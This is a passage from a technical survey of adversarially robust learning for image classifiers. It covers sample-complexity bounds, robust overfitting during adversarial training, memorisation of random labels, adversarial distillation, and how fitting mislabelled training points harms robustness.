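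Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\nu=5$ and $r=0.5$, and every value of $\theta$ is 1 or −1. The average score of a correctly labelled example is about 10,000. A learner that knew $\theta$ exactly would lose 5,000 of it to the attack and still be right almost every time. The averaging learner does as follows:

| Training examples | Score lost to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | about 0% |
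| 5 | 9,800 | about 57% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 99.6% |
| 25 | 5,800 | almost 100% |

The classifier's ordinary accuracy is above 99.9% in every row. If the dimension rises sixteenfold to 160,000 and the noise doubles to 10, one example still gives the same ordinary accuracy, but keeping the attack's share of the score the same requires four times as many examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $\nu\le d^{1/4}/32$, the averaging learner needs only $64r^2\sqrt d$ examples to have a robust test error of at most 1% with high probability, for any radius $r$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For smaller radii, one example is enough.

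### Why a better learner cannot close the gap

To rule out the possibility that the averaging learner is simply a poor one, Schmidt and colleagues assume that $\theta$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and ask what any learner could infer about it from $N$ examples. The best estimate is the vector $m$, which is the average $w$ multiplied by $N/(N+\nu^2)$. Given the sample, new examples of classes +1 and −1 come from distributions of the same shape, centred at $m$ and $-m$ respectively.

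If no entry of $m$ is larger than $r$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both clouds are then centred at zero and coincide, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The largest of the $d$ values of $m$ exceeds a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is where the logarithm in the result comes from. If

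$$N\le\frac{r^2\nu^2}{8\ln d},$$

every learner has an average robust test error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. With $\nu$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the required number of examples therefore lies between order $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and order $r^2\sqrt d$.

The lower bound is weak at moderate sizes. For $d=160{,}000$, $\nu=10$ and $r=0.5$, a sharper version shows that every learner's robust error averages at least 46% after one example. For two or more examples it is almost uninformative, although the averaging learner needs dozens. The bound also averages over all possible $\theta$, so a learner with prior knowledge of $\theta$ could do better. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into image classifiers might help in the same way.

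### Data on which the gap disappears

The gap depends on the kind of data as well as its dimension. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern, and each value of an input matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. One training example is again enough for good ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need order $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithms, to withstand even small attacks. A classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example.

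As predicted, adding a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for a given robust accuracy on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously.

In their other experiments, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than the same level of ordinary accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to see ordinary accuracy level off well before robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, an adversarially trained network reached 87% ordinary and 47% robust test accuracy. Its robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on the training set than on the test set. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, and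 the gap between robust training and test accuracy was small.

### When no sample size is enough

The Gaussian result concerns one family of distributions, but learning theorists usually look for a number of examples that is enough for every distribution. In ordinary classification, such a number exists for any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension. Any classifier from the class that fits that many examples will probably do well on new ones.

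Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this guarantee fails for robustness. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation set for which no sample size is enough if the learner must choose its classifier from the class, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust test error.

Suppose the learner sees 1,000 examples. Take 3,000 points whose balls do not overlap, all with the true label +1. Every classifier in the class labels all 3,000 points correctly but misclassifies one point inside each of 1,000 of the balls. The class contains a classifier for every choice of 1,000 balls, and no two classifiers share a misclassified point.

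The VC dimension is 1 because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If a classifier labels both inputs −1, it is the only classifier that labels either of them −1, so no classifier can label one −1 and the other +1.

Now let the data come from only 2,000 of the 3,000 points, with equal probability. One classifier has all its errors in the balls around the 1,000 points that never occur, so its robust test error is zero. The training set contains at most 1,000 of the points, and the learner can find a classifier with no errors in their balls. But that classifier must have errors in 1,000 of the remaining balls, and the training set doesn't show which of these belong to the distribution. About half of them do, so the classifier has errors in about 500 of the distribution's 2,000 balls. Its robust test error is therefore about 25%, while its robust training error and its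 ordinary test error are both zero.

A larger sample would reveal all 2,000 points and solve this particular problem. To show that no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for samples of 1, 2, 3 and so on into one infinite class, which still has VC dimension 1. For each sample size, there is a distribution on which any learner that must choose its predictor from the class has robust test error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

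### Voting outside the class

In this example, the majority vote of any three different classifiers built for the same sample size has zero robust test error, although the vote is not itself a member of the class. No two of the classifiers share a misclassified point, so at least two are right at every point of every ball.

Montasser and colleagues turn this into a learner for any class of finite VC dimension $V$, assuming that some classifier in the class has zero robust test error. The learner robustly fits many small subsets of the training set, then uses boosting, a method for combining weak classifiers, to select a group of the resulting classifiers whose majority vote is correct at every point of every training ball.

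The vote generalises because a small part of the training set determines it. If $k$ of the $N$ examples determine the vote, the others serve as a test that it has passed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its robust test error is at most

$$\frac{k\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{N-k}.$$

For $N=50{,}000$, $k=500$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 11%.

The number $k$ is of order $V V^*$. Here $V^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is defined like the VC dimension but with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For linear classifiers $V^*$ is of the same order as $V$, but in general it can be as large as $2^{V+1}-1$, so the 2019 bound on the number of examples could be exponential in $V$.

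*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removes this exponential factor with a simpler learner. The learner draws about $V^*$ random samples with replacement from the training data, robustly fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote. With high probability, its robust test error is at most of order $V/N$, which matches the usual rate for ordinary learning.

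The proof compares two averages over new examples and random training samples $S$, where $f_S$ is the classifier fitted to $S$. For a single classifier, the robust test error is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_S\big(f_S(x')\ne y\text{ for some }x'\in B_p(x,r)\big)\Big],$$

which can stay large however many examples $S$ contains. A vote fails only where many classifiers are wrong at the same point, so the relevant quantity is

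$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_p(x,r)}\Pr_S\big(f_S(x')\ne y\big)\Big].$$

Montasser proves that this is at most of order $V/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Each classifier may have an error somewhere in the ball, but the errors fall in different places for different samples.

Learning can still take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that no learner relying on robust fitting can succeed in general with fewer than $V^*$ fits, whatever the sample size. For some classes of VC dimension 10, $V^*$ is 2,047, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three fitted classifiers is enough.

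These results show how robust fitting can fail, but not that image classifiers fail this way. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practically interesting class of neural networks needs a learner outside the class. The 2026 bound doesn't settle the question for CIFAR-10 either, because a class of networks that can memorise every labelling of its 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so $V/N$ is at least 1.

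### The dimension factor for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers avoid this failure. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a proof by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not rise under attack. Robust fitting therefore carries over to new data once the number of examples is proportional to $d$. Yin and colleagues look for a finer measure that depends on the size of the weights.

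Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels. It assigns a random sign $\eta_i$ to each training example, finds the function in the class that agrees best with the signs, and averages the agreement:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E_\eta\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^N\eta_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

If losses lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier in the class has a robust test loss of at most its robust training loss plus

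$$2B\,\mathfrak R+3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity of the worst-case losses.

For a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the score in favour of the correct label to $y\,w\cdot x-r\|w\|_1$. Suppose the class contains all weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$. The attack term is the same for every example, so the random signs multiply it by their average, which has a size of about $1/\sqrt N$. The largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $Wd^{1-1/p}$, when all weights are equal in size. The complexity of the attacked scores is therefore at most

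$$\mathfrak R_{\text{ordinary}}+\frac{r\,W\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt N}.$$

Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, up to constants, and prove that the attacked complexity is never below the ordinary one. The extra term grows like $\sqrt d$ if the class limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights. If the class limits the $\ell_1$ norm instead ($p = 1$), the extra term does not depend on the dimension.

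*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm and describes exactly when the extra factor appears. For example, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $r$ can lower the score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so limiting the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is enough to avoid the extra factor.

For images, the extra term is modest compared with the ordinary term, despite its factor of $\sqrt d$. With $d=3{,}072$ and $r=8/255$, the extra term for $\ell_2$-bounded weights is $1.74\,W/\sqrt N$. If an image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, its $\ell_2$ norm is about 28, and the usual bound on the ordinary term is $28\,W/\sqrt N$. For linear classifiers of pixels, the attack therefore adds only about 6% to the bound. The attack also lowers the scores, so a given bound is less useful.

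Yin and colleagues prove that the attacked complexity of neural networks again has a lower bound that grows with the input dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they also bound a substitute for the worst-case loss, and limiting the $\ell_1$ norm of the first layer's weights removes that bound's explicit dependence on dimension. In their experiments, penalising the $\ell_1$ norm reduced the robust generalisation gap, and the gap grew with the input dimension. The theory concerns the worst classifier in a class, so it doesn't show that the dimension factor caused the gap in any particular network.

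### Spare room between the classes

The two classes in the Gaussian model overlap slightly because normal noise is unbounded. In *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) ask what changes when a hyperplane separates the classes with a margin.

If some hyperplane is at distance exactly $r$ from both classes, learning a linear classifier with robust test error $\beta$ can take order $d/\beta$ examples, even on distributions where an accurate classifier is easier to learn. This holds for every $\ell_p$ norm. If the distance is $r+\gamma$ instead, a number of examples that does not depend on $d$ is enough.

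A robust linear classifier has to fit a slab of thickness $2r$ between the classes. If the gap between them is exactly $2r$ wide, a slight tilt pushes the slab into one of the classes, so the learner must find the direction almost exactly. A wider gap leaves room for error in the estimated direction, just as a wide margin helps ordinary linear classifiers.

Separation helps here because the rule with more margin than it needs is linear. In Prach and Lampert's example of strings ending in a tiny number, the robust rule also has more margin than it needs, but it is arbitrary, so it can't be learned from a small sample. The wide separation of CIFAR-10 in pixel space therefore doesn't imply that a small sample is enough.

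### How robust accuracy grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of sample size by training networks with Lipschitz constant 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. They report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the Lipschitz constant guarantees the correct label under any perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255.

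Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy barely rose with more data while the training set was very small, and on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%. Extra computation on a fixed training set helped much less.

Prach and Lampert offer a possible reason for the steady gain per doubling. If a test image's label depends on a few nearby training images, the $n$-th image added to the set has a chance of order $1/n$ of being one of them. The sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of the sample size.

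Their full-data network reached about 62%. If the trend continued, reaching 95% would take about 6.6 more doublings of the training set, or nearly five million images. On the same trend, a network trained with a million generated images would reach about 84%. The best network of this kind that they cite, by Hu, Leino and Fredrikson, reached 78.1% with that many, and adding images without enlarging the network brought diminishing gains.

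Prach and Lampert also examined why ordinary accuracy needs less data. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, 3,072 directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on selected components:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
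| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance but are enough for 85% ordinary accuracy. A small perturbation can erase these faint cues, so a robust network has to rely on stronger ones. The strongest 16 components are easy to fit but generalise poorly. Without data augmentation, a network using only those 16 reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images. The string example is similar in that the faint cue generalises and the strong ones do not, but in CIFAR-10 the components in between support both kinds of accuracy.

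### Images without labels

Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) return to the Gaussian model and use self-training. They train a first classifier on just enough labelled examples for moderate accuracy, then use it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set. To get the final classifier, they multiply each of these examples by its predicted label, +1 or −1, and average the results.

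If the guessed labels are right two times out of three, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, which leaves about a third of $\theta$. This shorter vector works as well as $\theta$, because multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant does not change its answers. The noise shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. Carmon and colleagues prove that this method reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% with the same order of examples as fully labelled training, although the constant in their bound is 72 times larger. The additional examples that robustness requires can therefore all be unlabelled.

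"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to CIFAR-10, guessed their labels with an ordinary network, and trained a robust network on the combined data. Robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255 rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the earlier method TRADES, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training without a robust loss gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images alone did not provide robustness.

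The CIFAR-10 experiment used images that an image classifier had selected for their resemblance to CIFAR-10, so the SVHN experiment is a better test of how much labels matter. In that experiment, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 SVHN images without their labels to 73,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

Later work often uses images generated by a diffusion model instead of collected ones. The 78.1% network used such images, but its designers filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. So the method needs fewer CIFAR-10 images partly because it draws on a much larger data set.

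Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, restate the Gaussian result for methods that train a network to give consistent answers on altered versions of an image. They describe a gap between ordinary and robust error that grows like $\sqrt d/\log d$ and can be closed with on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled points. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so what grows must be the number of examples, as in the original theorem. They also note that these methods usually create their "unlabelled" points by altering the training images. The Gaussian argument needs new independent points so that their noise averages out, but an altered copy of a training image keeps much of the original's noise.

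## What happens when real networks are trained on perturbed examples?

During adversarial training, the gap between a network's error on training images and its error on test images develops over time. Rice and colleagues tracked both errors under a ten-step attack, using a common training schedule for CIFAR-10. The schedule lasts 200 epochs, or full passes through the training images. At epochs 100 and 150, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, drops to a tenth of its previous value.

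Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this pattern robust overfitting. Ordinary test error fell slightly between the same two points, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

### How general is the rise?

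Rice and colleagues found the same thing in both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ norm on every image set they tried, including ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Image set | Norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
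| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

Most of these runs used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The $\ell_\infty$ run on CIFAR-10 used a Wide ResNet, which has more units per layer, and the ImageNet run continued training a published 50-layer network. The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because the error varied by several points from one epoch to the next. An $\ell_2$ run on ImageNet, for which the paper gives conflicting radii, went from 63.0% to 94.8%.

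The sudden drop in the learning rate does not cause robust overfitting. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually also led to it, and their best epochs were worse than the best epoch with a sudden drop. On SVHN, where training began at a tenth of the usual rate, robust test error started to rise before any drop.

A weak training attack does not explain the rise either. Training against a one-step attack can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists only that attack. A stronger attack on the training images exposes this failure. In robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on its training images but loses robustness to the same attack on test images.

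### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch and discard the later ones. Rice and colleagues found that this matched nearly all the improvements on adversarial training that others had published by 2020. Their most direct comparison was with TRADES, a method that minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le r}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

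The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second is the largest change an attack can cause in the network's class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The TRADES paper reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain adversarial training early. When they trained TRADES to the end of their longer schedule, its robust test error rose to 50.6%. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, so the 43.4% result also used early stopping.

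Test data should not be used to choose the best epoch if the test is to be fair. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used the robust error on them to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest test error.

Other standard ways to reduce overfitting did worse than early stopping when used alone. At the end of training, robust test error was 53.0% with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, 48.8% with cutout, which masks a random square of each picture, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Combining these methods with early stopping gave little or no improvement over early stopping alone. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but it still rose late in training at every width.

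Extra data was the exception. With 500,000 additional images with guessed labels, as in the experiment by Carmon and colleagues, the best epoch had a robust test error of 40.2%. The choice of epoch still mattered, because robust test error fluctuated by almost ten points between epochs even after training error had levelled off, and averaged 47.1% at the end.

### Can a network robustly memorise meaningless labels?

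The bounds on network size describe the hardest data sets, so we can't tell from them whether a network of practical size can robustly memorise real images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and training a 28-layer Wide ResNet at the usual radius of 8/255. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image.

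TRADES fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are its results without weight penalties, data augmentation or other aids to generalisation:

| Training labels | Ordinary training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.7% | 99.7% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Random | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

The network is therefore large enough to withstand a ten-step attack on nearly all of its 50,000 training images, whatever their labels. Although the two networks have almost identical robust accuracy on the training set, one resists attacks on more than a third of test images and the other on almost none.

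Plain adversarial training fitted the random labels at a radius of 1/255 but failed at 2/255 and above. Larger networks, other optimisers, other learning rates and a weaker training attack did not help. TRADES succeeded with the same architecture, so lack of capacity can't be the reason.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss at a training example and $J(\theta)$ the largest loss in its ball. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most $Kt$. Then for any two settings of the weights,

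$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|_2\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|_2+2rK.$$

As $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero if the ordinary loss is smooth. The second term does not, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst point to a different part of the ball. The bound therefore permits abrupt changes in the gradient but does not prove that they occur. Measurements showed that they do occur in plain adversarial training, and that the gradients of TRADES change more smoothly.

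TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the unperturbed images first. During its first 25 epochs on random labels, ordinary training accuracy rose but robust training accuracy did not. Dong and colleagues then added the ordinary loss to plain adversarial training and gradually reduced its weight to zero, which allowed the network to fit random labels. The final objective was unchanged, so the difference came from the path training took.

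TRADES still fitted random labels at a radius of 16/255, but at 32/255 neither method came close to full robust training accuracy, even with true labels. A radius of 32/255, about 0.125, is more than half the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212, so no classifier can fit every image robustly at that radius. This may explain only a small part of the shortfall, since most images are much farther than 0.212 from any image of another class.

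The random-label networks are also a test of theories of the gap. If a measure of complexity explains robust generalisation, it should be higher for these networks, whose gap is 99 points, than for networks with true labels, whose gap is 62 points or less. Two measures based on the size of the weights failed this test, including one that appears in theoretical bounds on robust error, and so did the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A measure of how little the loss rises when the weights change was more reliable.

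### Local corrections around training images

Networks trained on true labels do learn something general, since they label most unperturbed test images correctly. Li and Li ask how this can coexist with a large robust generalisation gap. Their construction, described earlier, corrects an accurate but fragile classifier in the ball around each training example. Each correction needs few parameters. A small network can compute the distance from an input to the training example with about $d$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and two more ReLU units convert that distance into a value close to 1 inside the ball and close to 0 a little way outside it. A network of moderate size may therefore be large enough for the corrections but not for a rule that is robust everywhere, which can require exponential size.

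Li and Li study whether training produces such corrections, using the model of signal and noise patches described earlier. Their theorem is easiest to follow when each unit of the network cubes its weighted sum. If the signal has length $\alpha$ and $U$ measures how strongly the weights point along it, the signal contributes about $\alpha^3U$ to the score of an unperturbed example. An attack of radius $r$ reduces this to $(\alpha-r)^3U$. In the theorem, $r$ is so close to $\alpha$ that, in patches of 100 values, at most a tenth of the signal remains, which cuts its contribution to a thousandth or less.

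Every training example contains the same signal, so the network learns it first. This learning nearly stops once $\alpha^3U$ is of order 1. By then the loss on unperturbed examples is low, and the signal in attacked examples is too faint to provide much gradient. The noise takes longer to learn because each noise pattern appears in only one of the $N$ examples, but the attack leaves it intact. Training therefore keeps strengthening the weights along these patterns until those weights alone classify every attacked training example correctly, but the memorised noise does not help the network classify new examples.

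The theorem assumes a simplified form of training, in which the loss gives some weight to unperturbed examples and the attack moves inputs only along the signal. Real attacks change every pixel and could also disturb the noise.

Li and Li also trained image networks of several sizes. On CIFAR-10, they multiplied the width of a 34-layer network by 1, 2, 5 and 10, and robust training accuracy was 64.2%, 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%, respectively. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, small networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every image the same label after adversarial training. A network twelve times the original size reached 99.3% robust training accuracy. These results support the claim that robust fitting takes more capacity than ordinary fitting, but they do not show that the larger networks work by local corrections.

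### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Some training images may cause more of the overfitting than others. The usual training label puts full confidence in one class. Dong and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for attacked versions of images that lie close to a class boundary, and that robust test accuracy falls when the network memorises such targets. They observed no robust overfitting at small perturbation radii, where full confidence is easier to justify.

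They also found that different networks have high loss under attack on the same images. When they ranked the training images by this loss, about 92% of image pairs were in the same order for two networks with different random starts, and 89% were for two different architectures. The images with the highest losses were hard to recognise, and some may have had wrong labels. More and colleagues proved a theorem that fits this account. Under squared loss, a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a robust generalisation gap.

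Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the difficulty to the network rather than the labels. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and took each network at its most robust epoch. With the small architecture MobileNet-V2, all 60 networks failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The count was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. So for at least 3,658 of the images that every ResNet-18 failed on, at least one Wide ResNet succeeded. This suggests that most of those images are correctly labelled, although the Wide ResNets may have memorised some faulty labels by their most robust epoch.

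Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher on attacked images. A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. To explain this, they extend Li and Li's patch model. In the model, most examples contain a signal the student can learn, and a few contain a different signal that the student's weights cannot represent.

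If every training example contains the learnable signal, adversarial training drives robust test error towards zero. If a few training examples (between a constant number and a multiple of $\log d$) contain the other signal instead, robust test error is at least about one half, even though every test example contains the learnable signal. Once the student has learned that signal, the examples that contain it produce almost no gradient. The remaining examples keep changing the weights, and the student can fit them only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then add a memorised noise pattern to a new example and overpower its signal.

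The teacher determines how hard these examples push. Let $t$ be the teacher's probability for the correct label and $z$ the student's score in favour of it. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-t.$$

On an example whose signal the student cannot detect, $z$ starts near zero, so the slope is about $\tfrac12-t$. If the teacher is uncertain, with $t=\tfrac12$, the slope is zero and does not push the student to memorise the noise. If the teacher is confident, $t$ is close to 1 and the slope is about $-\tfrac12$, as with an ordinary label. Lee and Chung prove that with the uncertain teacher, the student's robust test error stays low for longer than a student with a confident teacher takes to memorise noise.

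The theorem requires an input dimension of at least order $N^2$. For CIFAR-10, $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, far more than the dimension of its images. The theorem also assumes that attacks during training change only the signal patch, while attacks at test time can change any patch. This mismatch alone does not cause the failure, since robust test error is low under the same conditions when all the signals are learnable.

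Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the theory. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training images with images that all their ResNet-18 networks had failed on. Robust test accuracy fell as they replaced more images, both under plain adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student did not fit the hard images.

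### How much do the remedies help?

If overconfident targets cause robust overfitting, softer targets should reduce it. The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is temporal ensembling. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that depart from it. The network can then remain unsure about hard images even late in training. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255:

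| Training method | Robust test accuracy, best epoch | Robust test accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Label smoothing (slightly less confident labels) | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Co-teaching (two networks select examples for each other) | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| Self-adaptive training (labels mixed with the network's predictions) | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Distillation with averaged weights | 50.4% | 49.8% |
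| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% |

The last three methods perform about equally well, and each removes most of the late decline. Their advantage over early stopping is much smaller. Stopping plain adversarial training at its best epoch gains 5.9 points over training to the end, and temporal ensembling adds another 2.9 at its own best epoch. The best epochs were chosen using the test set, which slightly inflates the results for all the methods.

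The choice of teacher has a larger effect in distillation. Lee and Chung compared two teachers under five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's entropy, which is zero for complete confidence and grows with uncertainty, on the images that the student architecture could not learn robustly. The averages over the five methods were:

| Measure | Confident teacher (entropy 0.059) | Uncertain teacher (entropy 1.882) |
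|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Decline in robust test accuracy after the best epoch | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Robust generalisation gap | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy. The evidence is stronger across a larger collection of published robust networks, where teachers with higher entropy on the hard images tended to produce more robust students. Teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust students.

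Even with the uncertain teacher, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images ranged from 22 to 31 points across the five methods. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues measured a gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 for plain adversarial training. Switching from the confident to the uncertain teacher narrowed the average gap by 25 points, but robust test accuracy under a 20-step attack rose by only 12.5 points, so roughly half of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images.

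A related gap appears in newer models that link images with text. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adapts such models by training the prompt. The adapted models were less robust on new classes than on the training classes at every learning rate and training length the researchers tried. With their own method, robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 averaged 27.5% on the training classes and 15.7% on new ones, over 11 image sets. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 60.0% to 39.0%, so much of this difference arises because the new classes are harder to recognise even without an attack.

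## When does fitting every training point exactly harm robustness?

Given enough training, large networks usually fit every label in their training set, including any wrong ones. This is called interpolation, and it amounts to robust memorisation at radius zero. Many interpolating models predict well on new data, although statisticians long expected interpolation to ruin accuracy there. This is known as benign overfitting. The robust test error of these models can still be high, because a misclassified region can contain few test points and yet lie within the perturbation radius of many.

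Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line of length 1 and the correct label is always "ship", but ten of the 1,000 training examples are wrongly labelled "cat". A classifier can fit them all by predicting "cat" on an interval of width 0.0001 around each wrong example and "ship" everywhere else. The ten intervals cover 0.1% of the line, so the ordinary test error is 0.1%. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.03 can push it into an interval from either side, so each wrong label makes about 6% of the line vulnerable, and ten at random positions make about 46% vulnerable on average. Narrower intervals would reduce the ordinary error but barely change the robust error.

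### Wrong labels near many test points

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that this can happen to every classifier that fits the training labels, however it was trained. Suppose $K$ balls of radius $a$ together have probability at least $c_1$, each has probability at least $c_2/K$, and no ball contains points of two classes. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If the number of examples satisfies

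$$N\ge\frac{K}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac K\delta,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $N$ labels has a robust test error of at least $c_1$ at radius $2a$.

In the proof, a training example falls into a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/K$. The chance that the ball contains no mislabelled example among the $N$ is at most $e^{-N\eta c_2/K}$, which is at most $\delta/K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball therefore contains a mislabelled training example, and the classifier fits its wrong label. Two points in the same ball are at most $2a$ apart, so an attacker can move any test example in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

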